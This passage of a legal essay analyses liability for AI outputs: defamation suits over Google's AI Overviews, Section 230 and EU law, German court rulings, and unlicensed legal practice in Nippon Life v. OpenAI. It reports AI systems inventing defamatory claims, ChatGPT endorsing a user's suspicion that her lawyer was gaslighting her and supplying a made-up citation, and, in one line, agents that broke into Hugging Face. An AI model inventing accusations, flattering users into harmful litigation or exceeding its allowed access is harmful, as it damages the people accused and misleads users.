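None of these cases involved a summary of search results, but the suits over Google's AI Overviews do. The best known is *Wolf River Electric v. Google*. Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land reports that former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. According to Wolf River, none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, which would make it a hallucination.

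Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. A federal judge sent it back because Google missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running collection of posts on such cases. The dispute over venue has not produced a ruling on whether Section 230 covers an AI Overview.

A federal court in Illinois has gone further with a similar claim. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says an AI Overview reported that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not contain this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Google had argued that its overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, and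 pointed to a disclaimer that AI may make mistakes. Keene's example also shows why naming a source cannot be enough to make a statement third-party content, since any invention would then be protected if the model credited it to an encyclopedia.

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 outputs of its AI products, including false statements that he had a criminal record. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists Google's three arguments, which concerned damages, publication to third parties and Google's state of mind. Google did not invoke Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had also not relied on Section 230 in a suit against it. Companies may omit an argument for tactical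 reasons, but both companies had much to gain from Section 230 if they thought it was a strong defence.

### The case for immunity

A company's strongest case for protecting its summaries is the faithful paraphrase. If the false review of the roofer is protected when the service quotes it, it seems arbitrary to remove the protection because a model wrote "kept the deposit" instead of "never came back", since the false claim still comes from the reviewer. The service is also no better able to check whether the roofer did the work than it was when it displayed the original review. If every rewording exposed services to liability, they might quote long passages where a short account would help readers more, or refuse to summarise any page that contains an accusation.

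The statute's text supports this argument up to a point. Congress listed digesting content among the functions of protected services, and *Zeran* covers decisions to alter content as well as to publish it. Crowell & Moring therefore advise companies to label AI outputs and keep evidence that each one derives from what users wrote. In a trial over a paraphrase, that evidence would let a court compare the output with what users wrote, line by line.

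Users also supply information. Someone who tells a chatbot to write a false story about a neighbour has provided the accusation and perhaps most of the details. Reason quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and "the user deliberately circumvents them". It also cites Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the user as co-creators. Treating them as co-creators would not protect the company, because (f)(3) covers anyone responsible even in part. The company also can't rely on user input against Wolf River's claim, since customers who search for a contractor's name don't supply an accusation.

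### The case for liability

The argument for liability starts from the word "another" in Section 230(c)(1). When a model invents a settlement, the injured company has no other author to sue. Brown reports in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI* that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?*. Cox's view, given decades after the law passed, does not bind courts, but it is also the natural reading of the text for invented statements.

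A search company can test its summaries against their sources, as can the operator of the hospital's summariser. A rule that made companies liable for what their models add, but not for what was already in the sources, would give them a reason to do this testing.

Such a rule would also change what happens after a complaint. Under *Zeran*, a service keeps its protection for third-party content even after being told the content is false. For a company's own statements, a warning can be important evidence of fault. A public figure has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and repeated warnings make that easier. Keene says he first complained to Google in May 2025 and was still finding false claims in September 2026.

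Without Section 230, plaintiffs would still have to prove falsity, publication and fault, and sometimes damage, so companies would not be liable for every error. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 even though the ChatGPT output at issue was indisputably false. Defamation law therefore already filters out some weak claims, which reduces the need for broad immunity.

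Section 230 has been valuable to companies largely because judges could use it to end a case before the expensive exchange of evidence. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it this protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision because services large and small will now have to fight long lawsuits. The cost will be greatest where it is unclear whether Section 230 covers an output. A company that has paraphrased a review faithfully may be entitled to protection, but if the judge considers its contribution a question of fact, it could spend years in court before an appeals court agrees.

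## Own content and third-party content in European law

Under Section 230, an American review site stays protected from liability for a customer's false accusation even after the injured business complains. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a service that stores other people's content only if the service acts once it knows the content is illegal. Both laws mainly protect services from liability for content that someone else supplied, so a company that publishes AI-written summaries has to argue that the summaries are not its own content to claim that protection.

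### Three exemptions and the neutral-role test

The DSA took over three exemptions from liability from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000.

| Exemption | What the service does | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4) | Transmits a user's information or provides access to a network | It does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information |
| Caching (Article 5) | Stores information temporarily to make later transmission more efficient | It does not change the information, follows the usual rules on updating it, and removes its copy on learning that the original has gone |
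| Hosting (Article 6) | Stores a user's information at the user's request | It does not know that the content is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out |

An internet provider that carries an e-mail is a mere conduit, and a review site that displays a customer's complaint is a host. The DSA's preamble lets a conduit make technical changes during transmission if they preserve the integrity of the information, a condition that resembles the recoverability test for converting data. The preamble lists search engines among intermediary services but leaves it to courts to decide, case by case, which exemption applies to them.

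An AI-written summary fits none of the three exemptions well. Its provider selects and changes the information, which rules out the first two. Hosting covers information that a user provides, but someone who searches Google provides only the query, and the owners of the web pages did not ask Google to store a summary they had never seen. Under the preamble, the exemptions also do not cover information that the service itself provides.

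The Court of Justice of the European Union developed a general test before the DSA. In *Google France* (2010), the fashion house Louis Vuitton and other companies objected that advertisers could buy their brand names as search keywords. The court held that the hosting exemption applies only if the service plays a neutral role, meaning that its conduct is merely technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knows nor controls the data it stores. Google could charge advertisers and remain neutral, but any part it played in drafting the message beside an advertising link would count against it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court added that a marketplace takes an active role when it optimises the presentation of particular offers or promotes them. A 2021 judgment about YouTube limited this idea by holding that automatically indexing and recommending videos does not by itself give a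 platform specific knowledge of illegal ones.

With most earlier software, the words "technical, automatic and passive" described the same thing, but a language model's summary can be automatic without being passive. It is automatic because no employee reads it before publication, but the process is hardly passive when the software generates every word. German courts have now treated such summaries both as search results and as the company's own statements. A court will tend towards the first view if it emphasises the automation and towards the second if it emphasises the drafting.

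### The German precedents

German courts usually decide these disputes under *Störerhaftung*, the liability of anyone who interferes with another person's rights. An injured person can obtain an injunction without proving fault. A direct interferer causes the harm, while an indirect interferer only contributes to it, for example by linking to a defamatory page, and usually has to act only after a complaint. A search engine becomes a direct interferer if it adopts other people's content as its own instead of just helping users find it. Courts judge whether it has done so from the perspective of a reasonable average user, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has urged restraint before finding that a service has adopted someone else's content.

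That court ruled on Google's autocomplete function in 2013. Google had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after the name of the founder of a company that sold food supplements. The court regarded the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's program had formed the word combinations from users' searches. Even so, it required Google to check a suggestion only after learning of a possible violation, so treating the suggestions as Google's own content did not make Google liable for them from the start.

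In 2018 the court ruled on ordinary search results. It found that a search engine cannot reasonably be expected to check pages before listing them, because people need search engines to make sense of the internet and the operator has no contact with the pages' authors. The operator has to act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a law firm's commentary, gives child pornography as an example of such a violation.

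### The Munich judgment

Two Munich publishers, a parent company with 12 imprints and its subsidiary, sell their books and magazines through the online shop Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26, reproduces the AI Overviews shown for this search on 20 and 26 January.

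The first began with "Yes" and stated that Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money from customers who had already paid, digital content that stayed locked after payment, and frequent changes of name. It advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The second described unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people could not remember. Both linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with, and both cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

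The publishers complained by letter and e-mail on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company, so Google's system was evidently able to distinguish the two.

The court granted most of the injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. PPC Land identifies three grounds in the court's reasoning, and they are not equally strong.

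The court first pointed out that the overviews used their own words and structure. They answered the query with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used, and finished with advice. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. This reasoning would cover nearly every AI Overview, because the product is meant to reword and rearrange other people's pages.

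The judges put most weight on claims that did not appear in any source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of switching names. This is the most convincing ground because nobody else had made those claims, which is also why an invented claim falls outside Section 230.

The third ground was that the publishers had no other remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, the victim of a false statement that takes some research to disprove could not stop anyone from repeating it. This argument explains why Google should not have a search engine's lighter duties, but it assumes that the statement is Google's own. It is much weaker when a linked page contains the claim.

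The court also explained why the precedents of 2013 and 2018 did not help Google. Google cannot investigate every page it lists, but it can compare its own overview with the linked pages without contacting their authors. Autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview gives an answer. People need search engines to use the internet, but they do not need AI Overviews, because a list of links already makes the mass of data manageable. That last point proves little on its own, because people also managed without review sites, which still benefit from the hosting exemption.

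Google could not rely on that exemption, because it had done more than store other people's content. This made little difference in the Munich case, since Article 6(4) of the DSA allows courts to order even an exempt host to end an infringement. The exemption would matter far more in a claim for damages, which was not before the court.

Because the publishers had complained, the judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. TCI Rechtsanwälte's commentary points out the risk of requiring a company to prevent false statements it hasn't been warned about. The safest course would be to stop the AI from saying anything negative about anyone, which would make it useless to someone who wants to know whether an e-mail is a phishing attempt. A duty that starts with a complaint, as in the autocomplete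 case, would largely avoid this problem.

### Why the links did not protect Google

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can open the links. The court replied that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. German press law already applies this principle to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The judges considered an AI Overview similarly complete in itself, and the two in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable. They added that the product would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. American device law exempts some decision support software because its users can check the output, but those users are health professionals rather than ordinary people searching the web.

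A clearer warning might have helped Google. TCI Rechtsanwälte report that current overviews end with a warning in small grey type that AI responses may include mistakes. They could not tell from the judgment whether the warning was already there in January, and they doubt that it is prominent enough to restore the rule that liability starts with a complaint.

### Reviews, opinions and the claims the publishers lost

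A statement can be Google's own content and still be lawful. German law generally requires people to tolerate true statements of fact, and it protects even unfounded opinions. The Munich court classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion but prohibited it because it was based on the false connection with other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has treated some platforms' selection of posts as protected expression.

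Some of the prohibited claims were not clearly invented. Google submitted online reviews in which customers complained about poor service and about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. Because the claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to prove that they were true. The court found that it had not, since reviews by unknown users do not prove that a complaint is true. Google also could not argue that it was only passing on the reviews, because it had written the claims itself, in words that the reviews did not contain.

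This part of the judgment could affect more companies than the part about invented claims. If a search service turned the false review of the roofer, "They never came back", into "The roofer takes deposits and does no work", a German court following the Munich judgment could require the service to prove the accusation. Writing "a customer says" might help, because readers could still recognise the accusation as the customer's, but the Munich judges did not decide whether it would.

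The publishers lost on two points. The first was the statement that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The second was the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means and pursued debt collection. The court found this claim in neither overview and treated it as a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the first overview, which ends by warning of a known scheme that works exactly this way. The court still applied an important rule, that an implied claim can be prohibited only if it is a claim of fact and readers cannot avoid drawing it from the text.

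### The Berlin judgment

Four days later, another regional court assessed the same product differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, a part of Google Search where users can ask a model questions and follow up on its answers. Users who searched for "scent twins", cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes, got texts that named imitations of the company's brands and linked to the sellers. The company accused Google of using its trademarks and of unfair competition.

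Under EU law, a business uses a trademark only if it controls the use and the mark appears in its own commercial communication. Under *Google France*, Google does not itself use the brand names that advertisers buy as keywords. The Berlin court applied the same reasoning to the AI texts. It held that Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content, and that a reasonably attentive user would see the texts as a new format for search results, not as advertising by Google. The court found no sign that the system preferred pages belonging to Google's advertisers. It rejected the unfair competition claim because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors.

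| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | Damage to the publishers' reputation | Trademark use and unfair competition |
| Relation to the linked pages | Added claims that none of them contained | Stayed close to them |
| What users see, according to the court | A complete answer that they have no reason to check | A summary of other people's pages |
| Who determines the content, according to the court | Google, through its algorithms | Mainly the people who published the pages |
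| Google's own content? | Yes | No |

SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the judgments do not necessarily contradict each other, because the Berlin texts largely stayed within the search results while the Munich overviews added claims and advice. Trademark use is also a narrower question than authorship. A magazine that compares perfumes writes its own article, but it does not use the brand names to sell perfume. The Berlin court could therefore have rejected the trademark claim even if it had considered the texts Google's own content.

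The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Whether Google controls the text, and how ordinary users understand it, should not depend on which branch of law the claimant relies on. Each court is partly right about control. Google decides how the system weighs sources and whether it gives advice, but not what an overview states about a particular perfume. The Berlin court went further than it needed to when it thought users would recognise a summary of other people's content even if the text did not refer to its sources. That reasoning cannot protect a claim that appears in no source, because there is no third-party content for users to recognise.

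In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to the traditional European distinction between content providers and intermediaries. The firm points out that search engines have long used automated processes to rank, organise and present information, and questions whether putting the result into natural language should automatically make it the provider's own. This is a fair objection to Munich's argument about words and structure, but it does not answer the argument about invented claims. The firm also relies on an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat every output as authored by the provider. This support is weak, because a voluntary code on transparency does not settle who is liable for a false statement.

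### Other rulings and the state of the appeals

The Frankfurt Regional Court had already considered an AI Overview in September 2025. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that a group of doctors objected to a description of penis enlargement surgery, and that the court examined whether AI errors could obstruct competition. According to PPC Land, the judges thought it "entirely possible" that an incorrect overview could be unlawful on this basis, partly because overviews can reduce visits to other websites. They rejected the application because the text, read in full, was "ultimately not false". Authorship may matter less under competition law, which concerns how a dominant company treats other businesses, but a claim still seems to require an incorrect statement.

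A later ruling extended the Munich approach to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of the Aachen Regional Court of 24 September 2026. A doctor and former university professor learned that AI Mode attributed another professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment disputes to them. The doctor complained to Google the same day and later through a lawyer, but Google declined to act. The court prohibited the statements and remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. The court relied on both Google's knowledge and its role in producing the text, so the order does not establish that Google would have been liable before the first complaint.

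In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging. The examples are cases from Munich and Frankfurt, a Hamburg order against a chatbot's false statement, and a judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm under unfair competition law. The convergence is less complete than these examples suggest. They leave out Berlin, and the Hamm case concerned a chatbot on the website of a company that sells beauty treatments, which has a much weaker claim to be an intermediary than a search engine does.

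Most of this law is provisional. The courts in Munich, Berlin, Frankfurt and Aachen all ruled on urgent applications, which courts can examine again in full proceedings. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google had announced it would appeal against the Munich judgment. Google had one month to do so, but no appeal decision appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The Federal Court of Justice may consider the subject first through the Hamm case, in which the judges allowed a further appeal.

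### A faithful but selective summary

None of these rulings settles what happens when a summary invents nothing but leaves out something important. Suppose 170 customers praise an online bookshop in their reviews and 30 complain that nobody answers the phone. An AI Overview reads, "Customers report that the shop does not answer its phone." Thirty customers do report this, and the complaint is true, but the overview leaves out the praise.

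Under Munich's first ground, the sentence is Google's own content because the model chose the words. The second ground does not apply, because the claim has sources. Under the Berlin approach, the sentence is a search result in a new format. The neutral-role test is also inconclusive. Mentioning 30 reviews and leaving out 170 resembles the promotion of particular offers in *L'Oréal v eBay*, but the YouTube judgment accepted automatic selection.

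The better view is that the selection is Google's own content, even if the complaints are not. Each reviewer is responsible for one review, and none of them decided to leave out the other 170. A ranked list would still show the favourable reviews further down the page, but the summary omits them. Readers also expect gaps in some formats more than in others. In September 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne found no liability for a Google preview text that was shortened in the way readers would expect. An AI Overview has no such visible gaps, and the Munich court treated it as a complete answer.

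The bookshop would still probably lose, because the sentence is true and the text does not force readers to conclude that most customers have this complaint, even if some may. The roofer has a better case if an overview repeats the customer's accusation but omits the page where the customer withdrew it, because readers will naturally assume that the accusation still stands. In a 2005 ruling that the Munich judges cited on implied claims, the Federal Court of Justice held that a deliberately incomplete report should be treated like a false statement if the omission leaves an average reader with a false impression.

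The word "deliberately" is hard to apply here, because a language model does not intend to hide anything and no Google employee chose what to omit. But if the roofer complains and sends Google the customer's withdrawal, and Google leaves the overview unchanged, the omission is hard to excuse as an accident. This is a good reason to start liability for selective summaries when the company is notified, even if it is liable for invented claims from the beginning.

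The Munich court relied on checking an overview against its sources as a safeguard. That check would not help the bookshop, because 30 reviews support the sentence about its phone. To object to that sentence, Google would need a standard for how much the 170 favourable reviews matter, and the judgments do not contain one.

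## Legal information and legal advice

In cases about the unauthorized practice of law, American courts usually ask whether a statement is legal information or legal advice. General statements about the law are information, which anyone may give, while applying the law to one person's facts is advice, which only a lawyer may give. For example, a neighbour can tell a tenant how long landlords have to return a deposit, but might need a licence to tell her that her landlord now owes her $900.

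Each state has its own definition of practising law, and some cover more than giving legal advice. Nippon Life (2026), the insurer's complaint against OpenAI, cites Illinois decisions that also count preparing court papers and "legal instruments of all kinds" as practising law.

### Typists and self-help books

In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court considered a secretarial service that helped customers with do-it-yourself divorces for about $50. Marilyn Brumbaugh typed the papers, told customers where to file them and explained what would happen at the hearing. The court let her sell blank forms and type what customers had written, but barred her from asking them questions, telling them which forms they needed or correcting their errors and omissions. These limits made her strictly a conduit, so she would have had to type even a wrong wedding date as the customer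 wrote it.

New York had given authors much more freedom in *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967). Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, wrote *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller with trust forms and instructions for filling them in. He had no contact with his readers, but a lower court ruled that this was unauthorized practice. The state's highest court reversed that decision and adopted the reasoning of a dissenting judge, who had defined legal practice as advising "a particular person in a particular situation".

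A reader might still find his exact situation in Dacey's book, copy the matching form and rely on it completely. Dacey stayed within the law because he left readers to choose the form that fit their situation, while Brumbaugh broke it by helping her customers choose.

### Programs that ask questions

In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled on *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a Parsons Technology program with more than 100 forms, including wills and leases. Users answered questions about their circumstances, and the program suggested documents and adapted them to the answers. The court held that this went beyond publishing a book, because the program selected a form, customised it and created "an air of reliability" about the result.

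The court banned the program in Texas, but within months the legislature changed the statute and an appeals court lifted the ban. Under the new text, publishing or selling software is not the practice of law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The program could therefore be sold lawfully with a warning, although it still chose and customised documents in the same way.

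*In re Reynoso* (2007) concerned a website that prepared bankruptcy papers for $219. Customers typed in their debts and property. The software decided where each item belonged on the official forms, chose which property the customer could claim to keep, and added the legal citations. The site advertised the program as an expert system that knew bankruptcy law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals found that the operator had practised law, based on both the software's personalised choices and the site's claims of expertise.

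In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers of an online document service answered a questionnaire, and software used the answers to fill in a template. Employees then checked the document for completeness, spelling and consistency. LegalZoom compared this to selling a do-it-yourself kit. A federal court in Missouri disagreed because the customer received a finished document, not a blank form with instructions. It reasoned that people had programmed the software to apply Missouri law to customers' answers, much as a lawyer would after interviewing a client. The court left the final decision to a jury, but the parties settled before the jury could decide.

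Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached the opposite result for a similar product in 2021. Smartlaw, a contract generator from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked users a series of questions and assembled a contract from prewritten passages. German law restricts work on another person's specific affairs if it requires a legal examination of the individual case. The court found that Smartlaw did no such work, because the passages were written for many typical situations. It compared the program to a book of forms and said that users did not expect anyone to examine their own case.

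LegalZoom and Smartlaw both used fixed rules to turn customers' answers into documents. The Missouri court focused on the customer receiving a document built from personal facts, while the German court focused on the earlier stage, when Smartlaw's writers drafted text for customers they did not know. The German reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because the model composes each answer after the user has described the case instead of assembling passages written in advance. A provider could still argue that users know no lawyer has examined their situation.

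### Work that a machine could do entirely

*Lola v. Skadden* (2015) concerned whether a lawyer's document review counted as practising law. David Lola reviewed documents in North Carolina for the law firm Skadden at $25 an hour and wanted overtime pay, which federal law denies to people who practise law. According to his complaint, he looked for search terms that others had chosen, sorted documents into categories that others had set, and sometimes blacked out passages. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let the claim proceed, holding that someone whose document review consists of tasks that "could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law.

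In 2015 this definition was a sensible way of identifying work that needed no legal judgment, but it becomes circular when applied to language models. If software can sort documents but cannot draft a motion (a formal request to a court), then drafting is legal practice and sorting is not. Once a model can draft the motion, drafting stops being legal practice too, so neither the model nor a neighbour who drafts motions by hand for $50 needs a licence. A licensing rule built on this definition could never stop software from doing legal work, because any work software could do would fall outside the rule.

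A court could avoid this circularity by asking whether a person would need legal judgment to do the task, regardless of whether a machine can do it. Drafting a motion would then remain legal practice however good the software became. That reading fits the facts of *Lola*, where the firm's instructions left the lawyer almost nothing to decide. The decision also offers little support for a broader rule, since it was a non-precedential order about overtime that applied North Carolina's definition of legal practice.

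### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life filed its complaint in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre, who had insurance through her employer, received disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until November 2021 and sued when the payments stopped. The complaint alleges that in January 2024 she settled, gave up all further claims and received a payment, and that the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which normally prevents a plaintiff from suing again over the same claim.

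A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case. The lawyer replied on 7 January 2025 that this was impossible. Dela Torre uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT concluded that the lawyer was. She fired her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, prepared a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it on 13 February, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

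Dela Torre had meanwhile sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to that case. The insurer counts 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case. In the second, it counts 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests that the court accept certain facts without proof. One of those requests cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that does not exist. When someone later asked ChatGPT about this case, it produced a summary with the same invented citation.

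Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and helping her abuse the courts. It is seeking $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

It is still unclear which steps ChatGPT recommended and which Dela Torre chose herself, as the lawyers Forrest and Caravello point out in their podcast, *Containment and Counsel*. Nippon Life infers that ChatGPT wrote the papers, partly from their tone and from a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. By the insurer's own account, Dela Torre wanted to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT. That weakens the claim that ChatGPT induced her to do it, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT practised law, since a lawyer practises law even when the client already knows what she wants.

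OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. According to RTÉ, it argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. The company described ChatGPT as a research aid whose users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that whether her arguments were appropriate was a matter for the judge in her own cases.

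Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while describing it as a word predictor. The descriptions are compatible because a book of forms can also help a litigant without knowing anything. But neither description rebuts the licensing claim. The bankruptcy program in *Reynoso* had no knowledge either, and the Ninth Circuit still found that its operator gave customers personalised counsel.

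Nippon Life replied that a maker is responsible for its tool and that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model. The insurer also alleged that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It later cited an OpenAI report that described agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That evidence bears on intent, which matters for the interference claim, but it does little to establish whether drafting a motion is legal practice.

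Nippon Life's choice of statute may matter more. Under Illinois's Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s, "no person" may practise law without a licence. A 1917 Illinois statute bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied only on the Attorney Act. That act includes the phrase "himself or herself", which suits a human better than a company, but it also covers providing legal services "directly or indirectly", which helps Nippon Life attribute ChatGPT's work to OpenAI. Under the 1917 statute, OpenAI could not have relied on the word "person", though Nippon Life would still have had to show that ChatGPT's output was a legal service.

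Pierga (2026) argues in *GPT, Esquire* that a human who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would probably have been practising law. The article relies on *Togstad*, a 1980 Minnesota decision under which a lawyer takes on a client by giving advice that a reasonable person would rely on. OpenAI can answer that a reasonable person does not rely on a service whose terms warn against it. According to Nippon Life, however, OpenAI did not prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 2025, months after the motion to reopen.

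Nippon Life is also an unusual plaintiff for a licensing claim because it was the litigant's opponent. Kalish describes an 1841 Illinois decision, *Robb v. Smith*, which explained the limits on representation as protecting the litigant from unskilled "pretenders". Nippon Life's costs are real, but they come mainly from the number of filings, and a licensed lawyer who filed as many would have caused similar expense.

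The motion to dismiss was on hold for part of the summer while the court considered whether to reassign the case to another judge. The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

### One question in five wordings

Dela Torre's situation shows where the usual test applies and how much depends on the wording. Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court reopen a final judgment for a few reasons, including new evidence and misconduct by an opposing party. A motion based on either must be filed within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment.

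| Question | A good answer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the filing deadline for reopening a federal case?" | A reasonable time, and at most a year for some reasons | Stating the rule |
| "The court dismissed my case on 24 January 2024. When is my deadline?" | 24 January 2025 at the latest for those reasons | Adding a year to a date |
| "My lawyer made me sign a blank page. Which reason covers that?" | Not misconduct by an opposing party, but perhaps the catch-all reason | Matching the facts to the rule |
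| "Can you write the motion?" | A draft with facts and arguments | Choosing what to argue and what to leave out |
| "Should I reopen my case?" | Probably not, because you signed a release | Weighing the chances, costs and risks |

Taken literally, the usual test draws the line between the first two questions, because answering the second means applying the rule to one person's date. That seems too strict for a calculation that a calendar program could do. But the calculation depends on an earlier judgment that the one-year limit covers the user's reason for reopening the case, and the limit does not cover every reason.

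The third question clearly requires legal judgment. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's draft for Dela Torre relied on the rule about an opposing party's misconduct, although she was accusing her own former lawyer. The rule existed, and ChatGPT was right that a closed case can sometimes be reopened. The error was in applying the rule to her facts, which supports the traditional view that people need a lawyer for this step.

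The user can make the same question general by removing herself from it. "Which reason covers a litigant whose own lawyer made them sign a blank page?" could appear in a textbook with the same answer. Under a test based on wording, a user who knows how to phrase a hypothetical can therefore get an answer that someone who asks plainly cannot. Under the Illinois definition, the fourth request may be legal practice however the user phrases it, because that definition covers preparing court papers.

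The line between legal information and legal advice is also hard to maintain over the course of a chat. ChatGPT takes earlier messages into account, so a user who has already described her case may ask a general question about the law and receive an answer about her own case. Forrest and Caravello give the example of a tenant asking about a security deposit. The model may begin with the state's general rules, then describe what the tenant could be entitled to, then estimate the chance of success and offer to write the claim. Traditional research databases mostly returned cases containing the words a lawyer had typed in, so the lawyer still had to apply the law, estimate the chance of success and write the claim.

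### The New York bill

New York legislators tried to apply the licensing rules directly to chatbots. The April 2025 version of Senate Bill 7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred operators from letting their chatbots provide "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covered law, medicine and other licensed professions. Users could have sued for damages, and operators could not have avoided liability by notifying them that they were talking to a machine.

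The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, objected that the bill would stop chatbots from providing basic information (Clark, 2026, *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*). The bill covered only information that an unlicensed person could not lawfully give, so it did not go quite that far. But a company unsure which information that included would have had good reason to block harmless answers too. A committee of the state bar supported the bill with refinements, and the New York State Bar Association's *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026) called it an important step toward protecting the public.

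In May 2026 the sponsors narrowed the bill. The amended text from the New York State Senate would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person. This would clearly cover a chatbot that introduced itself as "Anna Reed, attorney" and advised a tenant, but probably not one that gave the same advice while presenting itself as a chatbot. The amendment replaced much of the test of whether software gives information or advice with a test of how the software presents itself.

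The amended bill also removed users' right to sue. Gonzalez (2026) had argued in March, in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, that people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot claims to be a doctor or lawyer. Under the amended version, only the attorney general could act, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and operators would not be liable if a user had deliberately got around their safeguards.

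The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists its last step as a return to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* shows the Assembly version in committee. In November, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI services to warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul saw possible conflicts with free speech protections, which also limit licensing laws.

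### Bad advice and no advice

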